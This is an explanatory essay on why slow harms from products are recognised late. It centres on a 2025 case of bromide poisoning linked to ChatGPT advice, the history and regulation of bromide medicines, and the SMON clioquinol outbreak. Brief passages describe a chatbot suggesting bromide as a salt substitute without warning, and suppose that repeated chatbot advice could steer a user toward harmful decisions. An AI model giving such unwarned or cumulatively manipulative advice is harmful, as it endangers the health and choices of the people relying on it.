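# Why Slow Harms from Mass-Market Products Are Recognised Late, and What This Means for AI Advice

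## The 2025 bromide case and how small doses build up

Some products injure people only after weeks, months or years of ordinary use. This is *slow harm*, which appears only after repeated or long exposure, each part of which seems harmless. Medicines, foods and household goods have all caused it, and some stayed on sale for decades after doctors first described the damage. Many people now also take advice, often daily, from chatbots, programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that answer questions in ordinary language. This raises the question of whether advice can also do harm that builds up. A medical case from 2025 involves both a slow poison and a chatbot, and people can easily draw the wrong lesson from it.

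### The case

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric or medical history, and he said at first that he took no medicines or supplements. The doctors found nothing wrong in a physical examination, but they admitted him because his blood chemistry was abnormal.

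The laboratory reported a chloride level of 126 mmol/L, where 98 to 108 is normal. A high chloride reading usually points to dehydration or too much salt. But doctors also look at the anion gap, which is the level of sodium (the main positive ion in blood) minus the levels of chloride and bicarbonate (the main negative ones). Blood carries no net charge, and the calculation leaves out some minor negative ions, so the gap is normally a small positive number. The man's was 141 − 126 − 36 = −21, so one of the readings had to be wrong.

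Many hospitals measure chloride with an electrode that also responds to bromide, a closely related ion. Rayamajhi, Sharma and Iftikhar (2023) explain in *Unexplained Bromide Toxicity Presenting as Hyperchloremia and a Negative Anion Gap* that bromide reacts with the test materials more strongly than chloride does, so a modest amount of bromide registers as a large amount of chloride. In their patient, an 82-year-old with hallucinations and repeated falls, the electrode gave a chloride reading of 135 mmol/L, while a colour-based method gave 103, a normal result.

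After consulting poison control, the 60-year-old's doctors concluded that he had bromism, a chronic bromide poisoning with mental, neurological and skin symptoms. A bromide test measured 1,700 mg/L, compared with an upper reference limit of 7.3 mg/L.

In his first 24 hours in hospital, the man grew more paranoid, saw and heard things that were not there, and tried to escape. The doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold and gave him intravenous fluids, electrolytes and risperidone, an antipsychotic. As he improved, he reported new acne, fatigue, insomnia, slight unsteadiness and great thirst. He also said he had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find advice only on cutting down sodium. He had studied nutrition at college, and decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online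 and used it in place of table salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital, came off risperidone before he left, and was still stable two weeks after discharge.

The diagnosis is solid, mainly because the man's blood bromide level was more than 200 times the top of the normal range and well inside the range in which earlier patients had fallen ill. His recovery alone does not show that bromide was the cause, because he also had an extremely restrictive diet and lacked vitamin C, vitamin B12 and folate, and the doctors treated several problems at once.

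ChatGPT's part is much less certain. The doctors never saw the chat log. They inferred from the dates that the man had used version 3.5 or 4.0, and they acknowledged that nobody will know exactly what he was told. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It added that context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why the user wanted to know. The news site 404 Media ran similar queries and got a similar result, according to Futurism's *Bro Moment*.

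Both tests show that the model could produce the suggestion, but not that the man received it as advice about food. A chemist can reasonably replace chloride with bromide for some purposes, and Eichenberger and colleagues suppose that what he read was probably about a use such as cleaning. Later retellings conveyed less of this doubt. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* presents the chatbot's suggestion as fact, while the title of the case's entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, does include the word "reportedly".

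### Why a harmless dose becomes a harmful amount

Bromide is a weak poison when taken once. IPCS INCHEM's *Bromide Ion*, an evaluation by United Nations food and health experts, lists 3,500 mg per kilogram of body weight as the single oral dose that kills half of a group of rats. But the body gets rid of bromide slowly.

The *body burden* of a substance is the amount present in the body at a given moment, and its *half-life* is the time the body takes to remove half of that amount. Bromide's half-life in humans is about 12 days, according to the *Background document to the Opinion proposing harmonised classification and labelling* (2024), a review for the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). This figure is based largely on a study of seven men who took a single dose and gave blood samples over the following 35 days.

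Suppose that someone takes the same dose, *D*, once a day. After one day a fraction *r* = 2^(−1/12), or about 0.944, of any bromide in the body is still there. The burden just after the *n*th dose is therefore today's dose, plus what remains of yesterday's, plus what remains of the one before, and so on:

*B* = *D*(1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*^(*n*−1)) = *D*(1 − *r*^*n*)/(1 − *r*)

As the days pass, *r*^*n* shrinks towards zero and the burden levels off at *D*/(1 − *r*), which is about 17.8 daily doses when *r* = 2^(−1/12). It levels off because the body clears a fixed share of its bromide each day, about 5.6%, and 5.6% of 17.8 doses is about one dose, the same as the daily intake.

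| Days of use | Body burden, in daily doses | Share of the final level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 6% |
| 7 | 5.9 | 33% |
| 12 | 8.9 | 50% |
| 30 | 14.7 | 82% |
| 60 | 17.3 | 97% |
| 90 | 17.7 | over 99% |

A substance with a half-life of six hours, taken on the same schedule, would never build up past 1.07 doses in the body. The man may well have taken the same dose on the day he went to hospital as on the first day, but by then his body held nearly 18 doses. Someone can therefore learn very little about the safety of a daily habit from its first few days.

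Body burden also differs from *cumulative exposure*, the total a person has received over time. After 90 days, cumulative exposure is 90 doses and still rising, while the burden has almost stopped rising. Harm from bromide depends on the burden, whereas harm from other products depends on cumulative exposure.

The formula can be checked against studies from the 1980s, in which researchers gave volunteers fixed daily amounts of bromide for about 12 weeks and measured the levels in their blood. *Risks to human and animal health from the presence of bromide* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2025), a review for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), collects the results. Converting a body burden into a blood level also requires the distribution volume, the volume of fluid through which the substance appears to spread. Two human studies estimated it at 0.408 and 0.274 litres per kilogram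 of body weight.

With those values, the formula predicts that 4 mg of bromide per kilogram per day produces a concentration of 173 to 258 mg/L. The volunteers averaged 171 (men) and 244 (women), and women in a repeat study averaged 257. For 9 mg per kilogram, the formula predicts 390 to 580, and the measured averages were 344, 394 and, in the repeat study, 638. The measured averages therefore fall outside the predicted ranges by roughly a tenth at most, which is accurate enough for this purpose.

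Doctors had noticed the build-up long before anyone fitted a curve to it. *What Happens to All the Bromides?*, a note from 1897, reported that a Dr Laubenheimer had measured the bromide excreted by epileptic patients. He found that patients retained large quantities for 14 to 21 days, and only then excreted it nearly as fast as they took it, contrary to the general belief at the time that the body excreted the salt quickly. The pattern matches a 12-day half-life, although the timing is somewhat faster, since that half-life implies that patients would be excreting only 55% to 70% of their daily intake after 14 to 21 days.

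### How much was the man taking?

The same arithmetic runs backwards, from the blood level to the daily dose. It needs an assumption about body weight, so take 70 kg.

With the larger distribution volume, the man's bromide was spread through 70 kg × 0.408 L/kg = 28.6 litres. At 1,700 mg/L, his body held about 49 g. The smaller volume gives about 33 g. After 90 days he would have been carrying the equivalent of 17.7 daily doses, which implies an intake of roughly 1.8 to 2.7 g of bromide a day, or 2.4 to 3.5 g of sodium bromide. We can also estimate his intake from the volunteer studies. If 9 mg per kilogram per day leads to 344 to 638 mg/L, and blood levels rise in proportion to the dose, then reaching 1,700 mg/L takes 24 to 44 mg per kilogram per day, or 1.7 to 3.1 g of bromide a day.

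These are small amounts, less than most adults eat in table salt. They are also below the 6 g a day that Bennekou and colleagues cite as the upper end of the usual dose when bromide was a common sedative and epilepsy drug.

The true figure was probably lower still, because the man had also given up table salt, which supplies chloride. The kidneys filter both chloride and bromide out of the blood and then reclaim most of each, and the two ions compete to be reclaimed. When chloride is scarce, the kidneys reclaim more bromide and less leaves in the urine, so giving up salt slowed the removal of the bromide he was taking.

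Bromide stays in the body much longer when the diet is low in chloride. IPCS INCHEM describes an experiment in rats in which the half-life of bromide was 2.5 days on a high-chloride diet and 25 days on a low-chloride one, so about ten times as much accumulates from the same dose. Bennekou and colleagues describe a Tibetan mastiff that took potassium bromide for epilepsy without trouble until its owner switched it to a food with 53% less chloride. The dog began to stagger and fall, and its blood bromide had reached 2,800 mg/L. It recovered as the level dropped to 1,500 mg/L.

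The human evidence is older and rougher. Around 1900, some doctors restricted patients' salt to strengthen bromide's effect. A. Pierce Clark's *Salt Starvation in the Bromide Treatment of Epilepsy* (1902) reported that this let doctors halve the daily dose, which is roughly what we would expect if the diet doubled bromide's half-life. With a doubled half-life of 24 days, a person carries about 32 daily doses after three months, and the man would have needed only 1.0 to 1.5 g of bromide a day to reach his blood level. A doubling is plausible, since the British government's *Bromine toxicological overview* gives a human range of 12 to 30 days. But nobody measured the man's own half-life, and if the laboratory drew his blood after the intravenous fluids had started to work, his intake was higher than any of these figures.

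The calculation also suggests when the harm began. Bennekou and colleagues cite 959 mg/L as a level that produces bromism. On a constant daily dose, the man would have passed that level after about two weeks if bromide's half-life was 12 days, or after nearly four weeks if it was 24. Either way, he may have spent two months above it before he went to hospital. This is only a rough estimate, because people vary a good deal in how much bromide they tolerate, and age and kidney function matter.

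The treatment, intravenous saline, contained the salt he had been avoiding, and its chloride helps the kidneys excrete bromide. Rayamajhi and colleagues report that saline combined with a diuretic can bring bromide's half-life below three days. After three weeks in hospital, the man would still have had a bromide level of around 500 mg/L with a half-life of 12 days, but less than 1% of the bromide would have remained with a half-life of three days.

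### Other ways for harm to arrive late

Bromide is an example of a substance that builds up in the body. The harm depends on how much has accumulated, so a blood test can reveal it at any time, and it usually recedes once the substance is gone. This makes it the easiest kind of delayed harm to detect and reverse, provided someone thinks to order the test.

Damage often remains after the substance has left the body. Alcohol is gone from the blood within a day or so, and a blood test on a sober morning shows none, yet years of heavy drinking can scar the liver. Loud noise leaves nothing in the body and still destroys hearing gradually. In these cases the harm depends on cumulative exposure, and stopping prevents further injury but may not undo the injury already done. The accumulation formula can be applied to the damage instead of the substance. If the body repairs nothing between exposures,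 *r* equals 1, and the total never levels off because each exposure adds to it.

Harm can also appear long after a single exposure. Survivors of the atomic bombs in Hiroshima and Nagasaki received most of their radiation in moments, and the excess cancers appeared years or decades later. Strictly speaking, this isn't slow harm because the exposure wasn't repeated, but investigators face the same long gap between cause and effect. Stopping the exposure helps with bromide and alcohol, but not when someone's only exposure ended twenty years ago.

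People tend to look for the kind of evidence that the last harmful product left behind, so it matters which pattern a new product follows. Finding no residue in the body would be strong evidence against harm from a poison like bromide, but hardly any evidence against harm from something that acts like noise.

### The recognition lag

The man's doctors suspected bromide early in his stay and had already begun treatment to remove it when a laboratory measurement confirmed their suspicion. They could act this quickly because bromism was in the reference books, after many earlier patients had suffered from it. When a product causes a new kind of harm, doctors don't yet have that help.

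The *recognition lag* is the time from the first harm done by a product to effective action against it. It has three stages:

- **To suspicion.** The stage runs from the first injury until someone in a position to investigate connects the injury with the product. A patient's private hunch does not end it, but a published case report might.
- **To established cause.** Suspicion has to become evidence good enough to persuade informed people who doubted it. This usually requires a comparison with people who did not use the product.
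- **To action.** The stage ends when something actually reduces the exposure, such as withdrawal, a limit on the dose or a warning that users follow. An announcement that changes nobody's behaviour does not count.

The dates are partly a matter of judgement, and the stages do not always come in order. A regulator can act on suspicion alone, before anyone has established the cause. But it is useful to distinguish the stages because they are delayed for different reasons. A faster reporting system shortens the wait for suspicion but does not make a government act on evidence it already has. Bromide medicines illustrate the second problem. Doctors knew bromism well in the early twentieth century, but Eichenberger and colleagues date the US Food and Drug Administration's removal of bromide to between 1975 and 1989.

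### One piece of bad advice and repeated advice

The man in the 2025 case was poisoned slowly by sodium bromide, which he took for some 90 days. AI advice may have led him to start, but as far as anyone knows, he may have consulted ChatGPT about it only once. The slow part of the harm was entirely chemical, so the case is not proof that AI advice itself can poison people slowly.

ChatGPT's advice was a trigger, but the exposure that harmed him was to the salt. If he had deleted his ChatGPT account after that first conversation and kept seasoning his food with sodium bromide, he would still have ended up in hospital. He could have gone on talking to ChatGPT every day without being poisoned by bromide if he had thrown the salt away.

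*Repeated AI advice* means guidance that one person seeks from a chatbot many times over weeks or months. If it does harm that builds up, the advice is the exposure, and each conversation corresponds to a daily dose of bromide. For example, someone might ask a chatbot every evening about a quarrel with a spouse and get answers that each look sensible but together push the couple towards a divorce that neither would otherwise have wanted. The bromide case provides no evidence on whether this happens or how often.

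The two problems also need different remedies. A reviewer could, in principle, find a single piece of bad advice in a transcript. The developer can test for it, as Eichenberger and colleagues did with one question, and train the model to add a warning or ask what the user has in mind. Repeated advice may cause harm without any one answer being faulty, so reviewers could approve every message in the log and still miss the harm. Similarly, a chemist who tested a single pinch of the man's sodium bromide for acute toxicity would have found little to worry about.

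The number of conversations is unknown because the log is missing. If the man went back to ChatGPT during those three months, described how he was feeling and was reassured, then both kinds of exposure were present. The case report contains no evidence that he did, but does not rule it out.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the suspected exposure is the conversation itself. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania became delusional while using a chatbot. No chemical with a known half-life explains her illness, and no blood test can establish its cause. Pierre and colleagues caution that it is still unclear to what extent chatbots bring on new illness in such cases or worsen existing illness.

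## Bromide medicines: known to be harmful early, removed late

Reference books in 2025 covered bromism, or bromide poisoning, because earlier generations had taken bromide as a medicine. For about a century, doctors prescribed and shops sold bromide salts for fits, bad nerves, headaches and sleeplessness. A detailed description of the poisoning was in print by 1877, but Americans could still buy bromide remedies over the counter in the early 1970s.

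### What doctors knew by 1905

Sir Charles Locock, an English physician, introduced bromide as a treatment for epilepsy and hysteria in 1857. In *The Abuse and Use of Bromides* (1877), a talk to a New York medical society, Seguin complained that doctors were giving it for an "almost endless list of diseases and symptoms", mainly because it quietened people.

Seguin had seen two degrees of bromism. Patients with the mild form were weak and drowsy, with cold hands and feet, slightly slurred speech, acne and a distinctive breath. Some of them had taken only moderate doses over a long time. The severe form could kill, and it could be mistaken for dementia, mania or general paralysis of the insane, a brain disease that doctors later traced to syphilis. He described an epileptic man who had taken potassium bromide for some months in doses of 90 to 120 grains (about 6 to 8 g). The man became violently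 manic, and asylum staff diagnosed general paralysis. Doctors stopped the bromide, and 13 days later he went home well.

A *stopping test*, which pharmacologists call dechallenge, means ending an exposure to see whether the harm recedes. Bromide has a half-life of about 12 days, so the man may have gone home with nearly half of it still in his body, but below the level that had made him ill.

So a specialist in 1877 could know the symptoms, cause and cure of bromism, but not how common it was. Seguin believed that severe cases were rare except early in the treatment of stubborn epilepsy. He also considered the consequences outside the clinic, citing a patient who fell asleep in a railway station and lost $400 to a thief. He expected that courts would one day have to decide whether someone with bromism could be guilty of a crime.

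He wanted doctors to keep using the drug. In epilepsy he raised the dose until slight bromism appeared, usually kept it at that level for months, and continued treatment for at least three years after the last fit. He thought epilepsy was the only disease that justified deliberately causing mild poisoning. This was reasonable for someone with frequent seizures, but not for people who took bromide for headaches or poor sleep at a druggist's suggestion, and such people became a large market.

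Manufacturers sold bromide medicines directly to the public. According to Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025), the Dr Miles Medical Company introduced Miles Nervine, a remedy for "nerves", in 1884, and Bromo-Seltzer, for headaches and hangovers, followed in 1888. Bromide became so familiar that "a bromide" came to mean a soothing cliché.

Many doctors still did not recognise the danger in 1896. That year Hodges, a professor of nervous and mental disease, told colleagues in Richmond, Virginia, that the profession ordinarily considered the salts harmless (*Some of the Unsuspected Effects of the Bromides*, 1896). He admitted that he had once believed this too, because his teachers had said so. Doctors commonly attributed the symptoms bromides caused to the nervous complaint they were treating.

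One of his patients was a woman of about 45 who was deeply depressed and afraid of losing her mind. A doctor had prescribed about 80 grains (about 5.2 g) of mixed bromides a day for pelvic pain, and she had gone on taking them for a year to help her sleep. She improved markedly within two weeks of cutting down and had almost recovered after a month. Her prescribed dose was well above the 2.4 to 3.5 g of sodium bromide a day estimated for the man in the 2025 case.

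A second patient, aged 65, provides stronger evidence. She had gradually raised her own dose from 60 grains a day to over 150. After about two months she left her house and tried to drown herself in a river. Her violent outbursts ceased when she stopped the bromide and came back only when she took it again, which makes it unlikely that she had improved just because an illness was ending by itself.

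Hodges also worried about the branded "headache" and "insomnia" cures, whose buyers were acquiring what he called the "bromo" habit almost without knowing it. He blamed doctors for failing to warn them. The report of Laubenheimer's measurements followed in 1897 and documented the build-up of bromide.

C. C. Stockard, an Atlanta doctor, made much the same complaint in a 1905 paper on bromide poisoning in *Selections and Abstracts*. He mentioned a dozen or more cases in a few years. Other doctors had sent him some of these patients. None of those doctors had recognised the poisoning, and most were giving more bromide to control its symptoms. One patient had received heavy doses for several weeks, then more to keep him quiet on the journey to Atlanta, and died within 48 hours of arriving.

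Seguin had given his talk 28 years earlier. His knowledge had reached some specialists, but not the doctors who wrote many of the prescriptions, let alone the people who bought Bromo-Seltzer.

### The blood test and the 8% figure

Until the 1920s, a doctor could confirm bromism only by stopping the drug and waiting, which required suspecting the drug first. A test for bromide in blood serum, the fluid left after blood clots, partly solved this problem in the mid-1920s. O. Wuth's *Rational Bromide Treatment* (1927) described new methods to American doctors in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. The test used about 10 cc of blood.

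The serum test helped most with patients whose symptoms suggested another illness. *Transitory Schizophrenias Produced by Bromide Intoxication* explains that some bromide psychoses looked exactly like ordinary paranoid schizophrenia to an examiner who did not know the patient's history or laboratory results. The difference became clear only when the psychosis ended. A serum reading could alert the examiner in time to stop the drug.

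It also allowed hospitals to count how many of their patients had bromide in their blood. A doctor's collection of cases includes only patients whom somebody suspected of bromide poisoning, but a laboratory can test every patient. C. P. Wagner and D. E. Bunbury tested the blood of 1,000 consecutive patients at the Colorado Psychopathic Hospital and reported in 1930 that 77 had bromide in their serum.

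Modern accounts often repeat that bromism caused about 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early twentieth century. The figure most likely comes from Wagner and Bunbury's count of 77 in 1,000, or 7.7%, although the match is not proof. Their paper is titled *Incidence of Bromide Intoxication Among Psychotic Patients*, so a reader who sees the title and the number could easily mistake all 77 for cases of poisoning.

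The number doesn't support that reading, because it is only the share of patients with bromide in their blood. Bromide's half-life is so long that a patient could test positive weeks after an ordinary course of treatment. Some patients were also already psychotic and began taking bromide because of their symptoms, and *Transitory Schizophrenias* distinguishes them from those whom bromide had made psychotic. People with bad nerves were the drug's main customers, so a psychiatric hospital would have found it in some patients even if it had never harmed anyone.

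If the test missed nobody, the share of patients with bromism at that hospital was therefore at most 7.7%, and probably lower. Chance adds a smaller uncertainty, since 77 positives in a sample of 1,000 are compatible with an underlying rate of about 6% to 9.5%. Colorado may also have differed from other places.

The other figures of the period do not settle the matter:

| Report | What it counted | What it leaves open |
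|---|---|---|
| Wagner and Bunbury, 1930 | 77 of 1,000 consecutive psychiatric patients with bromide in the blood | How many were poisoned |
| Hanes and Yates, 1938 | 400 cases of chronic poisoning at Duke Hospital in six and a half years | What share of all patients they made up |
| Dax, 1946 | 59 cases of overdosage, in the *British Medical Journal* | How common such cases were |

The Duke series comes to more than one case a week at a single hospital, which suggests that bromism was not rare. But we cannot calculate a rate from it without the number of people admitted. Psychiatric Times gives a range of 1% to 10% of psychiatric admissions and acknowledges that good documentation is hard to find. This range is a fairer summary than a single figure of 8%.

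Doctors also disagreed about how much bromide in the blood counted as poisoning. In 1939 one group counted only patients with more than 150 mg per 100 cc of blood, or 1,500 mg/L. The man in the 2025 case was psychotic at 1,700 mg/L, only just above that threshold. A survey with so high a threshold would miss many people whom the drug had made ill, while one that counted any trace of bromide would include many whom it had not harmed. The same group observed that physicians still often failed to recognise the condition, twelve years after Wuth's paper.

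### The calls for control and the FDA's rule

Bromide stayed on sale after the surveys. In 1957 *Bromide Intoxication and Quantitative Determination in Serum* described five more cases, one with the highest serum level yet reported. The article defended the 30-year-old test against critics who had suggested that such extreme readings were errors. It also called for a ban on dispensing bromides without a prescription. It argued that bromides might be mild but were not harmless, and that the people who took them were usually incapable of good judgement or moderation, a harsh description given that confusion and memory loss are symptoms of bromism.

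*Bromide Abuse* made a similar appeal in 1974, calling for doctors to be more aware of bromism and for the authorities to control the drugs more strictly. Of its eight patients, six were housewives and seven also abused alcohol. An official caution for bromide labels already existed, but anyone could still buy the products.

By this time the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had asked a panel of outside experts to review the sedatives, sleep-aids and stimulants sold without a prescription. Witnesses at Senate hearings in the 1970s had also warned that bromide accumulates in the body. *Competitive Problems in the Drug Industry* (Forbes, 1979), a report for the Senate committee that held the hearings, gives the panel's finding that a single dose of bromide had no effect and that continuous use carried a high risk of poisoning.

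Bromide's long half-life explains both parts of that finding. One tablet added too little bromide to the blood to calm anyone, so customers had to keep taking them to get an effect. As the bromide built up, it reached a level that brought sleep and then, if they continued, one that caused confusion. An epilepsy specialist could try to keep a patient between those two levels, but people treating their own insomnia had no way to do this.

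Forbes adds that an average adult who took the maximum recommended dose every day could become intoxicated in about eight days. The accumulation formula makes this plausible. After eight days the body holds about 6.6 daily doses, so for a 70 kg adult to reach 959 mg/L, a level that produces bromism, each daily dose would have to contain roughly 3 to 4 g of bromide. That is a large dose, but less than the 6 g a day that doctors once gave.

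The rule itself took four years. The FDA's *Rulemaking History for OTC Daytime Sedative Drug Products* has three main dates:

- On 8 December 1975 the agency published an advance notice of the rule, based on the panel's report.
- On 13 June 1978 it published a tentative version, for further comment.
- On 22 June 1979 it published the final rule, which gave companies until 24 December 1979 to comply.

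The final rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Drug products marketed as over-the-counter (OTC) daytime sedatives* (2013), names bromides alongside antihistamines and scopolamine, a drug that blocks certain nerve signals. Under the rule, no ingredient is generally recognised as safe and effective for this use. The rule also lists claims sellers had made, including "gently soothe away the tension" and relief from "simple nervousness due to common every day overwork and fatigue". Anyone who sells a product with such claims must first get it approved as a new drug. FindLaw still carried the rule as current law in January 2025.

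The tentative 1978 rule would have barred bromides from both daytime sedatives and sleep-aids, but the final 1979 rule covered only daytime sedatives. This may be why Eichenberger and colleagues, who reported the 2025 case, describe the FDA's removal of bromide as lasting from 1975 to 1989.

### Newer drugs or regulation?

By the time Forbes submitted her report in March 1979, three months before the FDA's final rule, manufacturers had already stopped putting bromides in sedatives and sleep aids. She remarked that consumers would not have to wait for the FDA's order to be safe from bromides. This timing casts doubt on Psychiatric Times's claim that regulation ended bromism as a common illness.

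Bromide had faced competition for much longer. Doctors had barbiturates from early in the twentieth century and tranquillisers from the 1950s, and both act without weeks of build-up. In shops, antihistamines replaced bromide, and by the late 1970s every sedative sold without a prescription contained one called methapyrilene. A company that could switch to a quicker-acting ingredient had a commercial reason to drop bromide, whether or not anyone had been poisoned by it.

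Published case counts are poor evidence for the decline in bromide poisoning. Hanes and Yates reported 400 cases at one hospital in the 1930s, while later papers reported five in 1957 and eight in 1974. But Hanes and Yates were counting everyone they could find, and the later papers described a few patients chosen to make a point. Journals also publish fewer reports of a disease once it is familiar, even if it is still common.

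Competition explains only part of bromide's decline. Bromo-Seltzer kept its bromide until 1975, long after alternatives were available, and dropped it in the year the FDA published the panel's report. No binding rule existed yet, but a manufacturer could see that one was likely. Newer drugs probably took most of bromide's customers, while the threat of regulation helped remove the last well-known brands and the final rule kept them from coming back. Sales figures broken down by ingredient would test this explanation, and could show that either competition or regulation mattered more than it suggests.

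The product that replaces a harmful one may not be safer. William Lijinsky, a cancer researcher, told Senate hearings in 1977 that methapyrilene reacts with nitrite, found in cured meat and saliva, to form a potent carcinogen. He had given 30 rats both substances together in their drinking water for a year and a half. Nine developed liver tumours, compared with one of 56 rats given nitrite alone. Lijinsky admitted that the experiment was flawed because no group received methapyrilene alone, so the drug might have caused the tumours without nitrite.

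In May 1979 the FDA announced that interim results from the National Cancer Institute showed methapyrilene to be a potent carcinogen in animals. The manufacturers announced a voluntary recall in June, only about two years after the first public warning. The comparison with bromide is not entirely fair, because regulators in the 1970s had powers and laboratories that Hodges's generation lacked. But those same regulators took four years over bromide, even though they had a century of case reports.

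### How long each stage lasted

The recognition lag starts with a product's first harm. Nobody recorded the first injury from bromide medicine, so we have to count from 1857, when Locock began using it.

| Stage | Begins | Ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| To suspicion | 1857, first use in epilepsy | 1877 at the latest, Seguin's talk | Up to 20 years |
| To established cause | 1877 | 1930, blood survey in Colorado | About 53 years |
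| To action | 1930 | 1975 to 1979, panel report to final rule | 45 to 49 years |

The total is about 120 years. The first stage was probably shorter than the table shows, because Seguin already drew on other doctors' cases, and Hodges credits two French authors, Rames and Huette, with the earliest report of mental disturbance from large doses.

The end of the second stage is the most debatable date. The stopping tests of 1877 arguably established the cause, or at least Hodges did in 1896, with a patient who relapsed when she took the drug again. In that case the second stage lasted at most 19 years, and the wait for action grows to about 80. The table uses 1930 because some authorities still called the salts harmless in 1896, and a laboratory measurement on unselected patients was much harder to dismiss than one doctor's recollections. Either way, most of the 120 years passed after competent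 doctors had described the harm in print.

Most users stopped taking bromide before 1975 because they had switched to other sedatives. The switch spared many people from bromism, though it was not a response to it. Nothing in the record before 1975 suggests that anyone would have taken bromide off the shelves if the newer drugs had arrived later.

### Bromide products still on sale

In Japan the largest remaining source is bromvalerylurea, a sedative that releases bromide as the body breaks it down. Most countries have banned its sale. *The Usefulness of Reduced Anion Gap and the Possibility of Pupillary Findings* (Nakayama, Itagaki and Endo, June 2024) reported that Japanese customers could buy it without a prescription in drugstores and online, and that 207 of Japan's 711 over-the-counter medicines for fever and pain (29%) contained it.

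Bromvalerylurea has a half-life of 2.5 hours, so almost none is left a day after a dose. The bromide it releases has a half-life of 12 to 14 days, so about 95% of the bromide is still in the body at that point. Someone who takes a painkiller containing bromvalerylurea every day for a chronic headache will feel each tablet wear off while the bromide accumulates.

Nakayama and colleagues' patient, a 34-year-old woman, had swallowed 108 tablets at once in a suicide attempt. Bromvalerylurea is a little over a third bromide by weight, so she took in about 3 g of bromide, no more than the man in the 2025 case probably consumed in a day or two. Her coma must have come mainly from the sedative itself. Slow bromide poisoning also occurs in Japan, among people who take the painkillers continuously for chronic pain.

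Other cases of bromide poisoning have come from various products. Psychiatric Times mentions a 2022 case of bromism from supplements bought online. It also reports that New York's poison centre found that a baby had been poisoned by Cordial de Monell, an illegal import from the Dominican Republic that contains potassium bromide and that sellers promote for colic and teething. Dead Sea salt, a bath product, has poisoned people who swallowed it.

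The same article raises a concern about Auvelity, an antidepressant that reached the US market in 2022 and contains 45 mg of dextromethorphan hydrobromide per tablet. But each tablet supplies only about 10 mg of bromide. In a 70 kg adult taking two tablets a day indefinitely, the bromide concentration would level off at 12 to 18 mg/L, less than a fiftieth of the level that produces bromism.

The American rule of 1979 applies to products labelled or promoted as daytime sedatives. It does not cover sodium bromide offered online simply as a chemical, as the salt in the 2025 case apparently was.

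## Why slow harm is blamed on something else

During the first stage of the recognition lag, before anyone suspects the product, doctors and families usually soon settle on another explanation for an injured person's symptoms, such as nerves, a virus or teething. Once they accept it, they have little reason to keep looking.

### When the harm resembles the complaint

People took bromide because they were nervous, irritable or low in spirits, and bromide poisoning could make these symptoms worse. Doctors therefore often blamed the illness instead of the drug, as Hodges complained in 1896. For example, when epileptic patients on bromide became irritable and forgetful, their doctors blamed the epilepsy. When Hodges suspended the drug, the irritability eased and often went away.

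Hodges had made a similar mistake himself. A woman consulted him about diarrhoea, which he thought had a nervous cause, and he prescribed 90 grains (about 5.8 g) of sodium bromide a day. She came back worse. He then learned that she had been taking several doses of potassium bromide a day for months, and had taken even more when his prescription failed. Hodges stopped the bromide, put her on rest and boiled milk, and she soon recovered. Diarrhoea often clears up by itself, so her recovery is weak evidence that bromide was the cause. But if Hodges was right to blame it, both he, a specialist, and his patient had treated an effect of bromide with more bromide.

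The patient who tried to drown herself had raised her bromide dose on her own. Hodges had ordered it as crystals to save her money, and he saw her only occasionally. When the permitted amount no longer soothed her as it had, she took more. She grew very nervous, and her family noticed spells of excitement but thought nothing of them. She raised the dose again.

The accumulation formula suggests that her trouble may have begun before she raised the dose. Hodges's original prescription of 60 grains a day contained about 3 g of bromide. A 70 kg adult on that dose would exceed 959 mg/L, a level that produces bromism, in one to two weeks, and this woman was emaciated, so she would probably have reached it sooner. Some of the nervousness she was treating may already have been bromism.

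Someone who gets a rash from a sedative soon suspects the sedative, because the rash is new. But if she took it for restlessness and it makes her more restless, she thinks her original complaint is getting worse. She then takes more of the sedative, which makes the restlessness worse.

Psychiatrists were still pointing this out 56 years later. *Bromide Intoxication*, a 1952 paper in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, explains that bromism still occurred in patients under medical supervision, partly because doctors missed the symptoms and did not realise that bromides could eventually worsen the disabilities they were prescribed to treat. It also warns that bromism might increase because new restrictions were making barbiturates harder to buy.

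The same confusion can hide the cause of a death. In the 1980s doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppress extra heartbeats, hoping to prevent fatal disturbances in heart rhythm. When a patient died suddenly, doctors assumed the heart disease was responsible, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When a Medical “Cure” Makes Things Much, Much Worse*. In 1989 a trial showed that patients on the drugs were much more likely to die than patients on a placebo. A doctor could not have learned this from any single death, because the disease and the drug killed in the same way.

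### SMON, a drug injury that looked like an infection

From about 1955, doctors in Japan saw patients who lost feeling in their feet after a bout of stomach trouble. The numbness spread up the legs, many had difficulty walking, and some went blind. One patient, Keiko Yamaguchi, had diarrhoea in early 1967 and numb toes a few weeks later. By the end of 1968, at 22, she was blind and paralysed from the waist down. Doctors named the disease subacute myelo-optic neuropathy, or SMON, after the spinal cord and optic nerve. By 1970 about 11,000 people in Japan had developed it, and an estimated 900 had died.

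An infection seemed the obvious cause of SMON because the illness began in the gut, came in local outbreaks, and appeared in patients' relatives and in doctors and nurses who treated them. Japan had a polio epidemic in 1960 and 1961, and some people called the new disease "adult polio", according to a history by Suzuka Hospital. Researchers reported finding an echovirus in patients, then a Coxsackie virus and a herpes virus, but other laboratories could not repeat the results. The press publicised the virus reports anyway, and patients faced discrimination because people thought they were contagious. Investigators also considered pesticides, but farmers, who handled them most, developed SMON less often than other people.

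The investigators also considered medicines. Many patients had taken one of two antibiotics, but the investigators dropped the idea in about 1967. They thought two different drugs were unlikely to both suddenly cause the same very unusual disease, and they knew that some patients had taken the drugs only after SMON had begun.

The two antibiotics were in fact the same drug, clioquinol, sold under two brand names. People in Japan took it for all kinds of bowel complaints. The argument from timing was also weak, because it depended on which symptom doctors counted as the start of SMON. When a patient took clioquinol for diarrhoea and later went numb, the illness came before the drug if the doctor counted the diarrhoea as the first sign, but after it if the doctor counted from the numbness.

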